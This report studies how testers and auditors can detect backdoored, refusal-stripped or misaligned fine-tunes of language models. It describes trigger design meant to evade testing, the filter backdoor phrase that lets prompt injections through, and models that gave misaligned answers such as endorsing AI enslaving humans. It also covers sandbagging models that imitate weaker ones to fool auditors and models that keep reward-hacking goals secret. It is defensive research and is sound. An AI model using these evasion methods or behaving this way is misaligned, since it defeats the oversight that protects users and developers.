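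One harmful reply does not prove tampering. Suppose the approved model responds harmfully to one prompt in 10,000, and the trigger appears in one prompt in a million. Sending the suspect model 3 million prompts will produce about 300 harmful replies at the approved model's usual rate and about three from the trigger. A tester who can also query the approved model can separate them with few extra queries, by sending each of those roughly 300 prompts to both models another ten times. A prompt with a reliable trigger will keep producing harmful replies from the suspect model and hardly ever from the approved one.

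### A trigger that is rare in testing can be common in use

The rule of three puts an upper bound on the rate of harm for prompts like the tester's, but whoever planted the backdoor will send different ones. Someone who knows the trigger can put it in every message, or in a web page that other people's AI agents will read. This lets them activate the backdoor whenever they want, even if the passphrase never turns up in a billion ordinary conversations.

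In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Lelle (2026) worked with a security filter that labels text as benign or as a prompt injection, which is an attempt to hijack an AI system with instructions in its input. Lelle trained the filter to label attacks as benign if they began with "per RFC 8472 section 3.2". (RFCs are numbered documents that describe internet standards.) The filter was 95% accurate on ordinary test data, about the same as a clean one, but it labeled every attack in the test as benign when the phrase was added to the front.

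When harm is accidental, ε times the traffic is a fair estimate of how often it will happen. When someone causes it deliberately, a low ε shows only that the trigger is well hidden, because the damage depends on how often they use the trigger and what each use achieves.

### Searching for an exact phrase

Trying every possible trigger becomes impractical as triggers get longer. If the trigger is an exact phrase of $L$ random tokens from a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, there are $V^L$ possibilities. Llama-3's vocabulary of 128,256 tokens gives about 16 billion two-token phrases and 2.1 quadrillion three-token phrases. A tester who sent 2.5 billion prompts a day, as many as ChatGPT receives, would need about 2,300 years to try all the three-token phrases.

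The tester could pack many phrases into each prompt, because a trigger may not have to be at the start. Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, planted three different backdoors in Llama-2-7B-Chat. The triggers worked 66–70% of the time at the start of a harmful question and 60–68% in the middle. With 1,000 phrases per prompt, the three-token search would take a little over two years, if the model still responded to the trigger among the 999 other phrases.

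The search becomes impractical for longer phrases. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) studies a model with a harmless nine-token Latin trigger that makes it switch from English to French. Llama-3's vocabulary allows about 10<sup>46</sup> nine-token phrases, and even the packed search would take around 10<sup>31</sup> years to try them all. Attackers can get this protection with simple triggers. The test backdoors in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) use three random words each.

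### Lower bounds for passive and adaptive testers

Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, asks how well any black-box tester could estimate a model's risk in use. The analysis uses two trigger rates, ε for test inputs and δ for inputs in use.

Imagine two models. One is safe. The other behaves identically unless the trigger is present, and then it does harm. A passive tester, who draws prompts at random, sees no trigger with probability $(1-\varepsilon)^m$. When that happens, the replies are exactly what the safe model would have given, so the tester has to give both models the same risk estimate. But their true risks differ by $\delta L$, where $L$ is the extra harm from a triggered input on a scale from 0 to 1. No single estimate can be close to both. Srivastava proves that for at least one of the models, the tester's average error is at least

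$$\frac{\delta L}{4}(1-\varepsilon)^m$$

For example, suppose the trigger appears in one test prompt in 10,000 but in 20% of inputs in deployment, and set $L=1$. After 1,000 prompts, there is a 90% chance that the tester hasn't seen the trigger. The true risk is 0 for the safe model and 0.2 for the harmful one, so by the bound the error is at least 0.045. The actual minimum is about twice that, because if the trigger hasn't appeared, the best compromise is an estimate of 0.1, which is wrong by 0.1 for both models. After 30,000 prompts, the bound falls to 0.0025.

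Srivastava constructs a case where an adaptive tester, who chooses each prompt after seeing the replies to earlier ones, gains nothing by adapting. A randomly chosen hash function assigns every possible input a number between 0 and 1, and an input is a trigger if its number is below ε. This scatters the triggers over all inputs without any pattern, so a clean reply doesn't help the tester choose the next prompt. Whatever the tester's strategy, the chance of hitting a trigger in $m$ queries is at most $m\varepsilon$, or 10% in the example above.

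The corresponding bound on the error is much weaker:

$$\frac{\varepsilon L}{4}(1-m\varepsilon)$$

This bound is only 0.00002 in the example. It contains ε where the passive bound has δ, because triggers scattered at random are, on average, as rare in use as in testing. Srivastava needs cryptography to make a trigger that is both hidden from adaptive testers and common in use. The limit on hits is therefore more useful to a tester, but it describes a worst case. An attacker who wants a backdoor to respond to a topic or a situation can't scatter its triggers at random, and a tester who gets one odd reply can follow it up.

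### When the harm leaks

Both bounds assume that the altered model matches the safe one exactly whenever the trigger is absent. Real fine-tunes usually cause small differences on inputs without the trigger, and change tests look for these differences. Sometimes the harmful behaviour itself also appears on such inputs, so the tester may find it without the trigger.

Lelle measured this by putting different phrases in front of attack prompts and counting how many the filter let through. He tested 30 poisoned filters, trained on 15 to 24 poisoned examples, and four clean ones. Across 15 phrases that didn't mention an RFC, the average share of attacks that got through was enough to flag 26 of the 30 poisoned filters. The gap between the share for the most effective phrase and the average share flagged 25. All the missed filters were trained on 15 to 19 poisoned examples, too few for even the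 real trigger to work reliably.

Neither measure flagged any of the four clean filters, but this was guaranteed because Lelle set the thresholds using those same filters. A different clean filter could easily score higher. Still, the result shows that blind testing can work much better than the miss formula suggests when the attacker has made no effort to contain the behaviour.

An attacker can make that effort, as Lamerton and Roger did by also training on refusals. If a model like theirs gave harmful replies in 1% of conversations about other politicians, a tester would need about 300 such conversations for a 95% chance of seeing a harmful reply. A tester could manage that, but only if they thought to run political conversations with extremists.

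### Triggers that fire on near variants

A model may also learn a broader trigger than its trainer intended. Lelle tested 42 phrases on a filter trained with 50 poisoned examples and found that the filter responded to almost any mention of an RFC.

| Phrase in front of the attack | Attacks let through |
|---|---|
| The exact trigger | 100% |
| Other RFC citations with a section number | 96% |
| RFC citations without a section number | 90% |
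| Citations of other technical standards, with a section number | 17% |
| Random rare phrases | 3% |

A tester could never have found the exact eight-token trigger by trying phrases at random, but any RFC citation would have been enough to detect the poisoning. When Lelle removed the exact trigger from the test phrases and kept five other RFC citations, both measures still separated all the poisoned filters from the clean ones.

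It is hard to predict which part of a trigger a model will pick up. When Lelle repeated the experiment with Llama-3.2-1B, the model learned the word "per" instead, and about 90% of attacks got through when they were preceded by any phrase beginning with that word. A trigger like that would appear very often in ordinary text. Another trigger, "system override authorized by admin token A7X", generalised far less. Slightly reworded versions still worked on the filter, but none of the other kinds of phrase tested did.

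Li and colleagues found that fragments of a trigger can work too. On Llama-2, the full trigger "BadMagic" got harmful answers to 70% of questions, "BadMag" to 66% and "gic" to 32%. On Qwen2.5-7B, the full trigger worked 50% of the time and "gic" only 6%. The fragments may not have caused all of these harmful answers, because training on answers to harmful questions can weaken a model's refusals even without a trigger. In *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs* (2025), a model trained on the trigger "James Bond" also responded to some extent to "James Bind" and "Jim Bond". Swapping the two words or dropping one made the trigger much less effective.

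Each variant of the trigger that also activates the backdoor raises ε. The gain is greatest for long, distinctive phrases that a model reduces to one word, and it may be small for a trigger that depends on several words together. The gain also seems to depend on how thoroughly the attacker trained the backdoor. Lelle's filter with 20 poisoned examples let through 53% of attacks with the exact trigger but only 26% of those with other RFC citations.

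### Choosing prompts from a threat model

A tester can raise ε much further by working out what an attacker might want and writing prompts for it. Suppose a model has a hidden loyalty like the one Lamerton and Roger trained, and one in a million ordinary chats would trigger it. With random chats, the tester needs about 4.3 million queries. The tester could instead list 1,000 politicians, write a suitable conversation for each, and run each conversation three times, for a total of 3,000 queries. If the right politician is on the list and the conversation meets the trigger condition, the chance of at least one harmful reply is $1-0.3^3$, or 97%.

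This saves queries only if the guess is right. If the model's flaw is that it plants bugs in one company's code, all 3,000 queries will miss it. Lelle describes the choice of test phrases as a coverage problem, which is tractable if attackers stick to a few common patterns but harder if they deliberately avoid them. It therefore makes sense to use some of the queries for random prompts, which at least give a valid upper limit on how often the flaw appears in ordinary traffic.

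### Estimating harm that has not happened yet

Simple sampling wastes information because it records each reply only as harmful or harmless. Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, instead estimate each query's elicitation probability, the chance that a reply to it shows the harmful behaviour. They can sample many replies, or calculate the probability of a particular harmful reply from the model's token probabilities. They then use the highest elicitation probabilities in a small test to forecast the highest in a much larger one.

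A query with elicitation probability $p$ has the score $\psi=-\log(-\log p)$. Among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of queries that score above $\psi$ falls roughly in a straight line as $\psi$ rises. To make the forecast, Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten highest scores and extend it.

For example, suppose the riskiest query in 100 has an elicitation probability of one in a million, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a probability of one in 10,000. Then $-\log p$ is 13.8 for the first and 9.2 for the second, so it falls by a third when the number of queries goes up tenfold. If that continues, it will be 6.1 for the riskiest query in 10,000 and 4.1 for the riskiest in 100,000, which correspond to probabilities of about 0.2% and 1.7%.

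When Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of their forecasts for misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. But they assume that test queries and later queries come from the same distribution, which is false for a trigger that only its owner uses. The forecast can also fail if the trigger occurs in ordinary traffic but is too rare to appear in the test. The probability of a harmful response may stay close to zero on queries without the trigger and jump to 70% on queries with it, and the test queries would not predict that jump.

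Angell and colleagues estimate small probabilities for one prompt at a time, using importance sampling. They adjust the model's activations to make an unsafe version that gives harmful replies more often. They sample replies $x_i$ from this version, $q$, and weight each harmful one by how much less likely it is under the original model, $p$:

$$\hat P(\text{harm})=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,h(x_i)$$

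Here $h(x_i)$ is 1 if the reply is harmful and 0 otherwise. This method needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than simple counting, and 500 samples are enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. Liu and colleagues' method does not need an unsafe version of the model. They generate many replies in parallel, pause at intervals, and make extra copies of the ones that seem to be turning harmful. They then weight the replies to keep the estimate unbiased. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) searches for changes to the model's weights that make the rare reply more common.

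These methods help when the prompt contains the trigger but the behaviour rarely fires. They don't help a tester find a prompt that contains the trigger, and they require access to the model's internals. A black-box tester who can see log probabilities can do something similar by checking whether harmful continuations are unexpectedly likely, but an API that returns only the top 5 to 20 tokens will usually omit a token with a one-in-a-million probability.

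*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) comes closer to the problem of an unknown trigger, because it estimates how often random inputs lead to a rare output. Wu and Hilton used small models with one, two or four layers, and measured how often each model's top choice for the next token was a particular target token. They ran each model about 4.3 billion times to establish the true probabilities, and chose targets with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimation method could use only 65,536 runs.

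Importance sampling gave the best results. It used the model's gradients, which show how each input token affects the output, to search for inputs that produce the target. Quadratic logit decomposition, which doesn't require finding such an input, did worse than importance sampling but better than simple counting. It records the model's final activations on random inputs, splits each into two uncorrelated parts, and recombines parts from different inputs. With 65,536 inputs, this gives about 4.3 billion artificial cases, and the method counts how many would produce the target.

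Wu and Hilton still find the second approach promising, and they illustrate why with a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input. SHA-256 is a standard cryptographic function that turns any input into a scrambled 256-bit number. Nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a chosen output, but it is easy to estimate the probability of that output by treating the hash as random. Similarly, a tester might be able to show that a model would do harm on some inputs without finding one.

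So far, this works only on a very small scale. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) reports that, for the rarest targets, the search for inputs often finds nothing and so estimates exactly zero, while the recombination method tends to overestimate. Parulekar and Liu's own method splits the path to the rare event into stages, estimates the chance of passing each one, and multiplies the results. It often did better than recombination when they penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally, but they too tested it only on models with up to four layers. It also needs the model's activations, so a tester with only API access cannot use it.

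## Do standard safety tests catch a fine-tune that removes refusals?

When a fine-tune removes refusals everywhere, a tester can look for the change with a standard set of harmful requests. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng et al., 2023) introduced such a set, now usually called HEx-PHI. It has 330 requests, 30 for each of 11 kinds of use that Meta and OpenAI prohibit, such as malware and fraud.

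The tester sends every request to both the reference model and the suspect model. Another language model scores each reply for harm. Qi and colleagues used GPT-4 to score replies from 1 to 5 and called the share that scored 5 the harmfulness rate. The tester then compares the two models' rates.

Comparing the approved model with the suspect one works best when both get the same neutral system prompt. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained the small model Qwen3-4B to accept harmful requests. With no system prompt, this training raised its acceptance rate from 0% to 100%. A system prompt telling the model to refuse harmful requests lowered the trained model's rate to 26%, and a malicious prompt raised the original model's rate to 76%. Either prompt would shrink the gap between the two models from 100 points to about 25.

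### How many requests are enough?

Suppose the reference model answers a share $p_1$ of the requests harmfully and the suspect model a share $p_2$. The number of requests to send to each model is roughly

$$n\approx\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% false positive rate, and the 0.84 to 80% power. For a rise from 4% to 8%, the formula gives about 550 requests per model. For a rise from 4% to 60%, it gives seven. That is too few for the approximation to hold, but a few dozen are plenty. With 30 requests per model, the tester would expect about one harmful reply from the reference model and 18 from the suspect model.

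HEx-PHI's 330 requests fall between these two cases. Starting from 4%, they give an 80% chance of noticing a rise to about 9.5%.

The tester can do better by looking only at the requests on which the two models differ. In the best case, the fine-tune adds harmful replies and removes none. Six requests that only the suspect model answers harmfully are then enough to suggest a real change, because six random differences would all go the same way only about 3% of the time. If the fine-tune raises the rate of harmful replies from 4% to 8%, around 200 requests give an 80% chance of finding six. Real fine-tunes also make some harmful replies harmless, so the number of requests needed is probably between 200 and 550.

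An overall rate can also hide a narrow change. If a fine-tune raises the rate of harmful replies from 4% to 60% for malware alone, the rate over all 330 requests rises only to about 9%. Within the 30 malware requests, the number of harmful replies rises from about one to 18. It makes sense to compare the models category by category, with a stricter threshold to allow for the 11 comparisons. This works only if the benchmark includes the category the attacker chose.

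### Ten examples are enough

Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 that a little fine-tuning can remove refusals. The table gives harmfulness rates for two chat models before and after fine-tuning. The "before" rates vary because each dataset had its own system prompt.

| Fine-tuning data | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama-2-7B-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
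| 10 examples of an obedient identity | 0% → 87.3% | 0% → 68.2% |
| Alpaca (ordinary instructions) | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly (ordinary instructions) | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

Fine-tuning on ten harmful examples cost less than $0.20 on GPT-3.5 Turbo and took five training steps on Llama-2. A tester could detect even the smallest rise in the table with fewer than 100 requests per model. The rates for the obedient identity may be higher than a tester would see, because Qi and colleagues measured them with the system prompt and phrasing from the training examples.

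The last two rows cover fine-tunes that were not meant to cause harm. Alpaca and Dolly are popular datasets of everyday instructions and answers, and training on either for one pass was enough to weaken refusals. Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally weakened them further.

Newer models have the same weakness. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) made 138 benign fine-tunes of eight chat models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. They counted how many of 288 harmful requests each fine-tune complied with. Compliance rose by at least 10 points in 84 of the 138.

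How much fine-tuning weakened refusals depended heavily on the training data. Across the main experiment's seven models, 200 steps of LoRA training on Alpaca weakened refusals in all 21 runs, raising compliance with harmful requests by a median of 22 points. Training on Dolly weakened them in 18 of 21 runs, and training on a set of coding instructions did so in 15. Maths problems and medical exam questions mostly changed compliance by only a few points, but the maths problems raised it by 23 to 35 points in OLMo-2-13B. Full fine-tuning weakened refusals more than LoRA did. The two models that Cao and colleagues fully fine-tuned complied with 41% to 84% of harmful requests.

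*RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that ordinary LoRA training on the same maths problems substantially reduced safety in Llama-3.1-8B. In Cao and colleagues' runs, that model's compliance stayed below 2% after the same kind of training. The difference presumably comes from the training settings or the safety tests, so a provider can't safely assume that a dataset is harmless because a model stayed safe after someone else trained it on that dataset.

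### Careless or malicious?

A benchmark score gives little evidence of why a model changed. Cao and colleagues' most compliant model, a benign fine-tune of Ministral-8B, answered 92% of harmful requests. That is as high as the rate Qi and colleagues got from GPT-3.5 Turbo after fine-tuning it on 100 harmful examples. Ministral started at 24%, so its rise was smaller than GPT-3.5 Turbo's, but a tester who saw only the final scores could not tell which trainer had meant harm. Change tests don't help either, since they detect both benign and harmful fine-tunes.

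When Cao and colleagues repeated a fine-tune with a different random seed, which changes details such as the order of the training examples, the rate of harmful compliance typically differed by about 5 percentage points and sometimes by as much as 26. With 550 requests, a tester can be confident that a rise from 4% to 8% is real, but a customer with no harmful intent could easily produce a rise of that size by chance.

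If nobody was supposed to train the model after approval, any clear rise in harmful replies is a good reason to withdraw it from service, whatever the cause. A fine-tuning provider has a harder decision. A rule against fine-tunes that raise the rate of harmful replies by 10 points or more would have blocked 61% of Cao and colleagues' benign ones. Blocking them would be defensible, because those models had become less safe, but it would turn away many paying customers. If the provider instead tolerates a rise of 25 points, an attacker can cause a rise that large without being blocked. Qi and colleagues also warn that attackers could look for the harmless datasets that most damage a model's safety.

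Some accidental harm is too narrow for a general benchmark to catch. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) describes models that behaved worse in one area after training on good examples related to it. Llama-3.2-3B gave misaligned answers in 31% of privacy tests after training on aligned privacy data, compared with 13% after training on safety data. In most other combinations, the damage stayed within the area of the training data.

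### When narrow training spreads

A model can also offer harmful advice to people who asked for nothing harmful. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026), Betley, Warncke and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer contained a security flaw without mentioning it. They first reported this case in February 2025. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, as they expected. It also gave alarming answers to questions unrelated to code. In some, it said that AI should enslave humans, and in one, it suggested a hitman to a user who was tired of her husband.

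Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment. To measure it, they asked the model eight open-ended questions many times, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. They had GPT-4o score each answer from 0 to 100 for how well it fitted human values, excluded incoherent answers, and counted any remaining answer that scored below 30 as misaligned. None of the original GPT-4o's answers were misaligned, compared with 20% for the fine-tuned GPT-4o and about 50% for a fine-tuned GPT-4.1.

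This helps the tester a lot, because someone who had never thought to check for insecure code could still notice from a few general questions that something was wrong. If the model gives misaligned answers 20% of the time, 14 answers give a 95% chance of seeing at least one misaligned answer, and at 50% five are enough. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that the effect differs from one question to another, so the tester should vary the questions.

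A refusal benchmark alone might miss these models, because they usually still refuse openly harmful requests. Models that Betley and colleagues trained to comply with harmful requests did not become broadly misaligned, so open questions alone might miss those. A standard test therefore needs both harmful requests and open questions.

Not every harmful fine-tune spreads like this. Training on secure code had no such effect, and training on the same insecure code had none at first when the user had asked for it, for example to teach a class. Betley and colleagues suggest that the model learns the apparent intent behind the answers as well as their content. The smaller GPT-4o-mini showed almost no emergent misalignment, so testers of small models can rely less on this effect to reveal a harmful fine-tune.

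### Hiding the spread behind a trigger

Betley and colleagues also found that fine-tuning can produce a model that is misaligned only when the user's message contains a trigger, such as a particular word. Later experiments gave conflicting results on how well a simple trigger limits the misalignment to messages that contain it.

*Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) used training data that consisted entirely of harmful advice, and every prompt in it ended with an instruction to put the answer between two tags. Models trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers to general questions 12% to 23% of the time when that instruction was present, and at most 1% of the time when it was absent.

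Zhao and colleagues' backdoored models misbehaved without the trigger much more often. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on 6,000 conversations with risky financial advice and put one of four triggers in the system prompt, such as a future date or a string of digits. The models gave misaligned answers to general questions 57% to 67% of the time with the trigger, but also 28% to 49% of the time under other system prompts. A tester would catch any of these models almost at once. The experiment with tags may have tied the behaviour more closely to the trigger because the harmful replies also had the special format, but the two experiments differ in other ways too.

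When Zhao and colleagues added a penalty for drifting from the original model, the rate of harmful answers to prompts without a trigger fell to between 2% and 5%, while the triggers worked about as well as before. If the approved model never gives such answers, a tester needs about 170 to 380 answers from each model to detect the remaining difference. That is still a small number, and Betley and colleagues' usual test, with 100 answers to each of eight questions, would be large enough.

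In 2023, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to drop its refusals when a request ended with three made-up words. They trained it on 100 harmful examples with the words at the end of each request, along with 100 examples of refusals to harmful requests without them. The fine-tuned model's harmfulness rate was 63.3% with the words and 4.2% without them, compared with 1.8% for the original model. On 330 requests without the words, a tester would see about 14 harmful replies from the fine-tuned model and six from the original. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about 7% of the time.

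### Triggers that nobody planned

A hidden trigger can also arise by accident. Researchers had proposed mixing harmless examples into the training data to prevent emergent misalignment. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) shows that this can hide the problem without removing it.

In one experiment, researchers trained GPT-4o on recipes. A fifth of the recipes were for fish and contained a poisonous ingredient, while the others were safe. The model gave no misaligned answers to the eight standard questions, and its score on TruthfulQA, a test of factual honesty, did not fall. But when they asked how to make a quick buck in the maritime industry, 4.3% of the answers were misaligned. When the prompt came from a user bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% were.

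Mixing insecure code with ordinary helpful chats produced a stronger effect. Even when 90% of the mix was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4% of the time. The rate rose to 25% when a system prompt asked it to write its answers as Python strings, although the questions had nothing to do with programming. With only 20% insecure code in the mix, the rate with that prompt was still 22%.

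Dubiński and colleagues also retested the fine-tune in which the user asks for insecure code for a class. GPT-4.1 still gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but when they wrapped the questions in a note about preparing class materials, the average rate of misaligned answers was 7.1%. The earlier experiment had seemed to show that training on insecure code is safe when the user asks for it for a class. It missed the problem because its questions didn't resemble the training data.

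The standard test can miss misalignment that remains after an attempt to repair a model. A GPT-4o model trained on insecure code and then on 10,000 helpful chats passed the test with almost no misaligned answers. With the Python format, 0.41% of its answers were misaligned, which is low enough that the extra training clearly helped.

### Triggers that never appeared in training

A model may respond to a trigger that its trainer never showed it. Researchers sometimes call this an inductive backdoor, because the model learns the trigger by generalising from other examples. Dubiński and colleagues explored the idea with a dataset from December 2025 work on odd forms of generalisation. The dataset contains 3,000 ordinary examples and 90 questions whose answers match Adolf Hitler's biography, such as a preference for Wagner's music. The 90 questions all ask for the answer in an unusual format,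 and few of the answers would look alarming alone.

GPT-4.1 models trained on this data behave normally until a user asks for that format. They then answer as Hitler, an identity that the training examples imply together but none states alone. In that format, the models gave his name as their own 31% of the time and also became more broadly misaligned.

Dubiński and colleagues then repeated the training with a system prompt that told the model to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying. Developers use prompts like this to give a reason for bad behaviour during training, hoping the model won't show it without the prompt. This mostly worked. In nine of ten training runs, the model almost never gave Hitler's name without the system prompt, even if the user asked for the unusual format. With both the format and the system prompt, it gave his name nearly every time.

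Other system prompts also brought the name back, although none were in the training data. A prompt asking the model to be funny when roleplaying had no effect on some of the trained models but made others give the name 90% of the time. Even an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters brought the name back in some models. Models trained with a different prompt gave the name only when the wording was very similar to that prompt, so it is hard to say how common these unexpected triggers are.

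Training on insecure code had a similar result. GPT-4.1 models trained on it under a system prompt that described the assistant as malicious and evil looked aligned without a system prompt, but gave misaligned answers when told to be honest or to seek the truth. The same instructions had no such effect on the original model or on one trained on secure code.

Testers can find some unplanned triggers by varying the prompt. Running the standard questions under a dozen ordinary system prompts and output formats would have exposed several of these models, and takes only a dozen times as many queries. But the persona appeared only when a particular format was combined with a related system prompt, and a tester is unlikely to try that combination by accident.

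### Which fine-tunes pass?

The table compares five of these fine-tunes. Rows 1, 2 and 4 use harmful requests, and rows 3 and 5 use open questions. The last column estimates how many standard prompts or sampled answers per model a tester needs for 80% power.

| Fine-tune | Standard test, before → after | With trigger or cue | Needed per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 harmful examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | None needed | Fewer than 10 |
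| GPT-3.5 Turbo, Alpaca | 5.5% → 31.8% | None needed | 30–40 |
| GPT-4o, insecure code | 0% → 20% | 65% in a coding context | 30–40 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, refusals removed behind three words | 1.8% → 4.2% | 63.3% | About 800 |
| GPT-4o, one-fifth poisonous fish recipes | 0% → 0% | 1.4–8.7% on three sea-themed questions | At least 2,000 |

The last figure is a minimum, because zero misaligned answers out of about 800 is compatible with a true rate of up to roughly 0.4%. If the true rate without a cue is zero, no number of standard questions will reveal the misalignment.

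Standard tests therefore catch blunt refusal removal, most emergent misalignment in large models, and many careless fine-tunes. They are likely to pass a model whose training data also included good behaviour in the situations the tests cover, which an attacker can arrange by adding a hundred refusals. Larger samples do little to fix this. Even if a tester used 800 requests and confirmed the small rise in the fourth row, the rise would look milder than the effect of fine-tuning on Alpaca, and a provider would have little reason to suspect a backdoor.

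## How often do auditors find a hidden behaviour by questioning the model?

A fixed set of test questions can only find behaviours that the questions cover. An auditor can follow up an odd reply, change the subject or pretend to be someone else. Researchers measure how well this works with auditing games, in which one team trains a flaw into a model and another team, which doesn't know what the flaw is, tries to find it. Researchers call the deliberately flawed model a model organism.

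### Games between human teams

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic held one of these games in 2025 and described it in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model to pursue reward hacking, which means getting high scores in training without doing what the scores are supposed to measure, and to keep that goal secret. Three of the four teams that investigated the model found the goal. Lamerton and Roger note that simply asking the model about it never worked under realistic conditions.

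Anthropic later had AI agents play the same game. According to Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, the most important tools for winning were interpretability tools, which read a model's activations, and a search tool for its training data, neither of which a black-box tester has. Even with these tools, a single agent won only 13% of the time, partly because agents got stuck on their first ideas. Pooling the findings of many agents raised that to 42%. Anthropic had used this game to develop the agents, so they might do worse on an unfamiliar one.

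*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether auditors can spot a model that hides its abilities. A dishonest developer could use this behaviour, called sandbagging, to get a dangerous model approved. The red team built five models. Two did worse on some tests unless the prompt contained a password, and three were harmless. It also gave some models odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, so that the auditors could not win by flagging everything strange.

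The auditors, a team of three or four people, had 160 person-hours for the first phase. They could read the models' test transcripts, try different prompts and use probes for signs of deception in the activations. They didn't trust the probes much and relied mainly on transcripts and prompts. In the second phase they had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models. The table shows how likely they thought each model was to be sandbagging.

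| Model | What it was | Phase one | Phase two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagged on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagged only on hacking puzzles | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Harmless, overused double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Harmless, sometimes switched languages | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Harmless copy of a small public model | 95% | 95% |

The auditors got one model right in the first phase and two in the second. The rules rewarded confident answers, so they probably overstated their confidence, but the errors are still striking. After the first phase they reported that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". This ruled out Yew, which was their trusted reference model with extra layers added that did nothing. They expected such a large model to be more capable and mistook its ordinary errors for sandbagging.

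The auditors missed Cedar because the red team had trained it to imitate the output probabilities of a much smaller model, so it made the mistakes a weaker model would make. The auditors tried a range of system prompts, including Bible verses, to see whether any made a model's score jump, but the harmless models' scores often jumped as much as Cedar's or more. The same kinds of black-box methods had worked better in a trial game with simpler models, where the auditors caught one of two sandbaggers, had some suspicion of the other, and flagged none of the harmless models.

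The auditors exposed Cedar by training it further on a single correct solution to a test problem, after which its scores rose sharply. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) likewise reports that a small amount of fine-tuning can bring out hidden behaviours when the tester doesn't know the trigger. Both methods require permission to train the suspect model, which someone who can only send prompts doesn't have.

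The game was in one way harder than checking an approved model for tampering, where the tester can compare scores with a reference model. The rules forbade the auditors to work out which models the five came from, because the original scores would have revealed the sandbaggers. On the hacking puzzles, Oak scored 13 percentage points lower without its password than with it. If the original model scores about as well as Oak does with the password, a tester would need at most about 230 attempts per model to detect the drop, by the sample-size formula from the previous section. This method works for a fine-tune that lowers a test score, but most of the harmful fine-tunes in this report leave test scores unchanged.

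### Ways of questioning a model

The simplest technique is to ask the model whether it has a hidden goal. The model may deny having one, or may be unable to describe a behaviour that it shows. Auditors therefore also use techniques that exploit how a chat model works. The model receives a conversation as one long document, with markers that show where each speaker's turn begins, and only continues the text.

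In prefilling, the auditor writes the first words of the assistant's reply and lets the model continue. One of Lamerton and Roger's prefills ends with "My loyalty is to", which a name would naturally complete. Another version presents the opening words as a hidden scratchpad, in case the model reveals more there than it would in a reply to the user.

In text completion, the auditor removes the chat format and gives the model a fragment to continue, such as the start of a letter or an internal memo.

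The auditor can also have the model write the user's side of the conversation by ending the prompt with the marker that opens a user's turn. A fine-tuned model has learned from conversations with particular kinds of users, so it may write messages like theirs and reveal what the training was about. If the auditor lets the model continue, it writes both sides of the conversation.

Writing and reading such conversations by hand takes a long time. Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, uses language models to do most of it. A researcher writes seed instructions describing in plain language what to investigate. For each instruction, an auditor model plans a scenario, such as a fictional company where the target model handles the email, then talks to the target over many turns. The auditor model can set the system prompt, invent tools and their results, prefill replies,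 and roll the conversation back to try something else. A judge model scores each transcript for qualities such as deception, and researchers read the most worrying ones.

The current version of Petri, Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, comes with over 170 seed instructions. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5.

A simulated scenario may not look real enough to bring out a behaviour that appears only in real use. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, scored how well Petri's coding audits pass for real interactions. The average score was 4.6%, and it rose to 32.8% when the auditor model could use system prompts, tool definitions and code from real deployments. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) also added measures to stop models from noticing that they are in a test. Giving an auditor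 this kind of material may have other effects, since *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) reports that an automated auditor's results can depend on the context it starts with.

### An investigator with ten guesses

Auditing games with human players are too slow and expensive to give reliable percentages. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore had an AI agent investigate 56 model organisms built from Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattering the user, show up in most conversations, while others, such as giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic, appear only in a particular situation.

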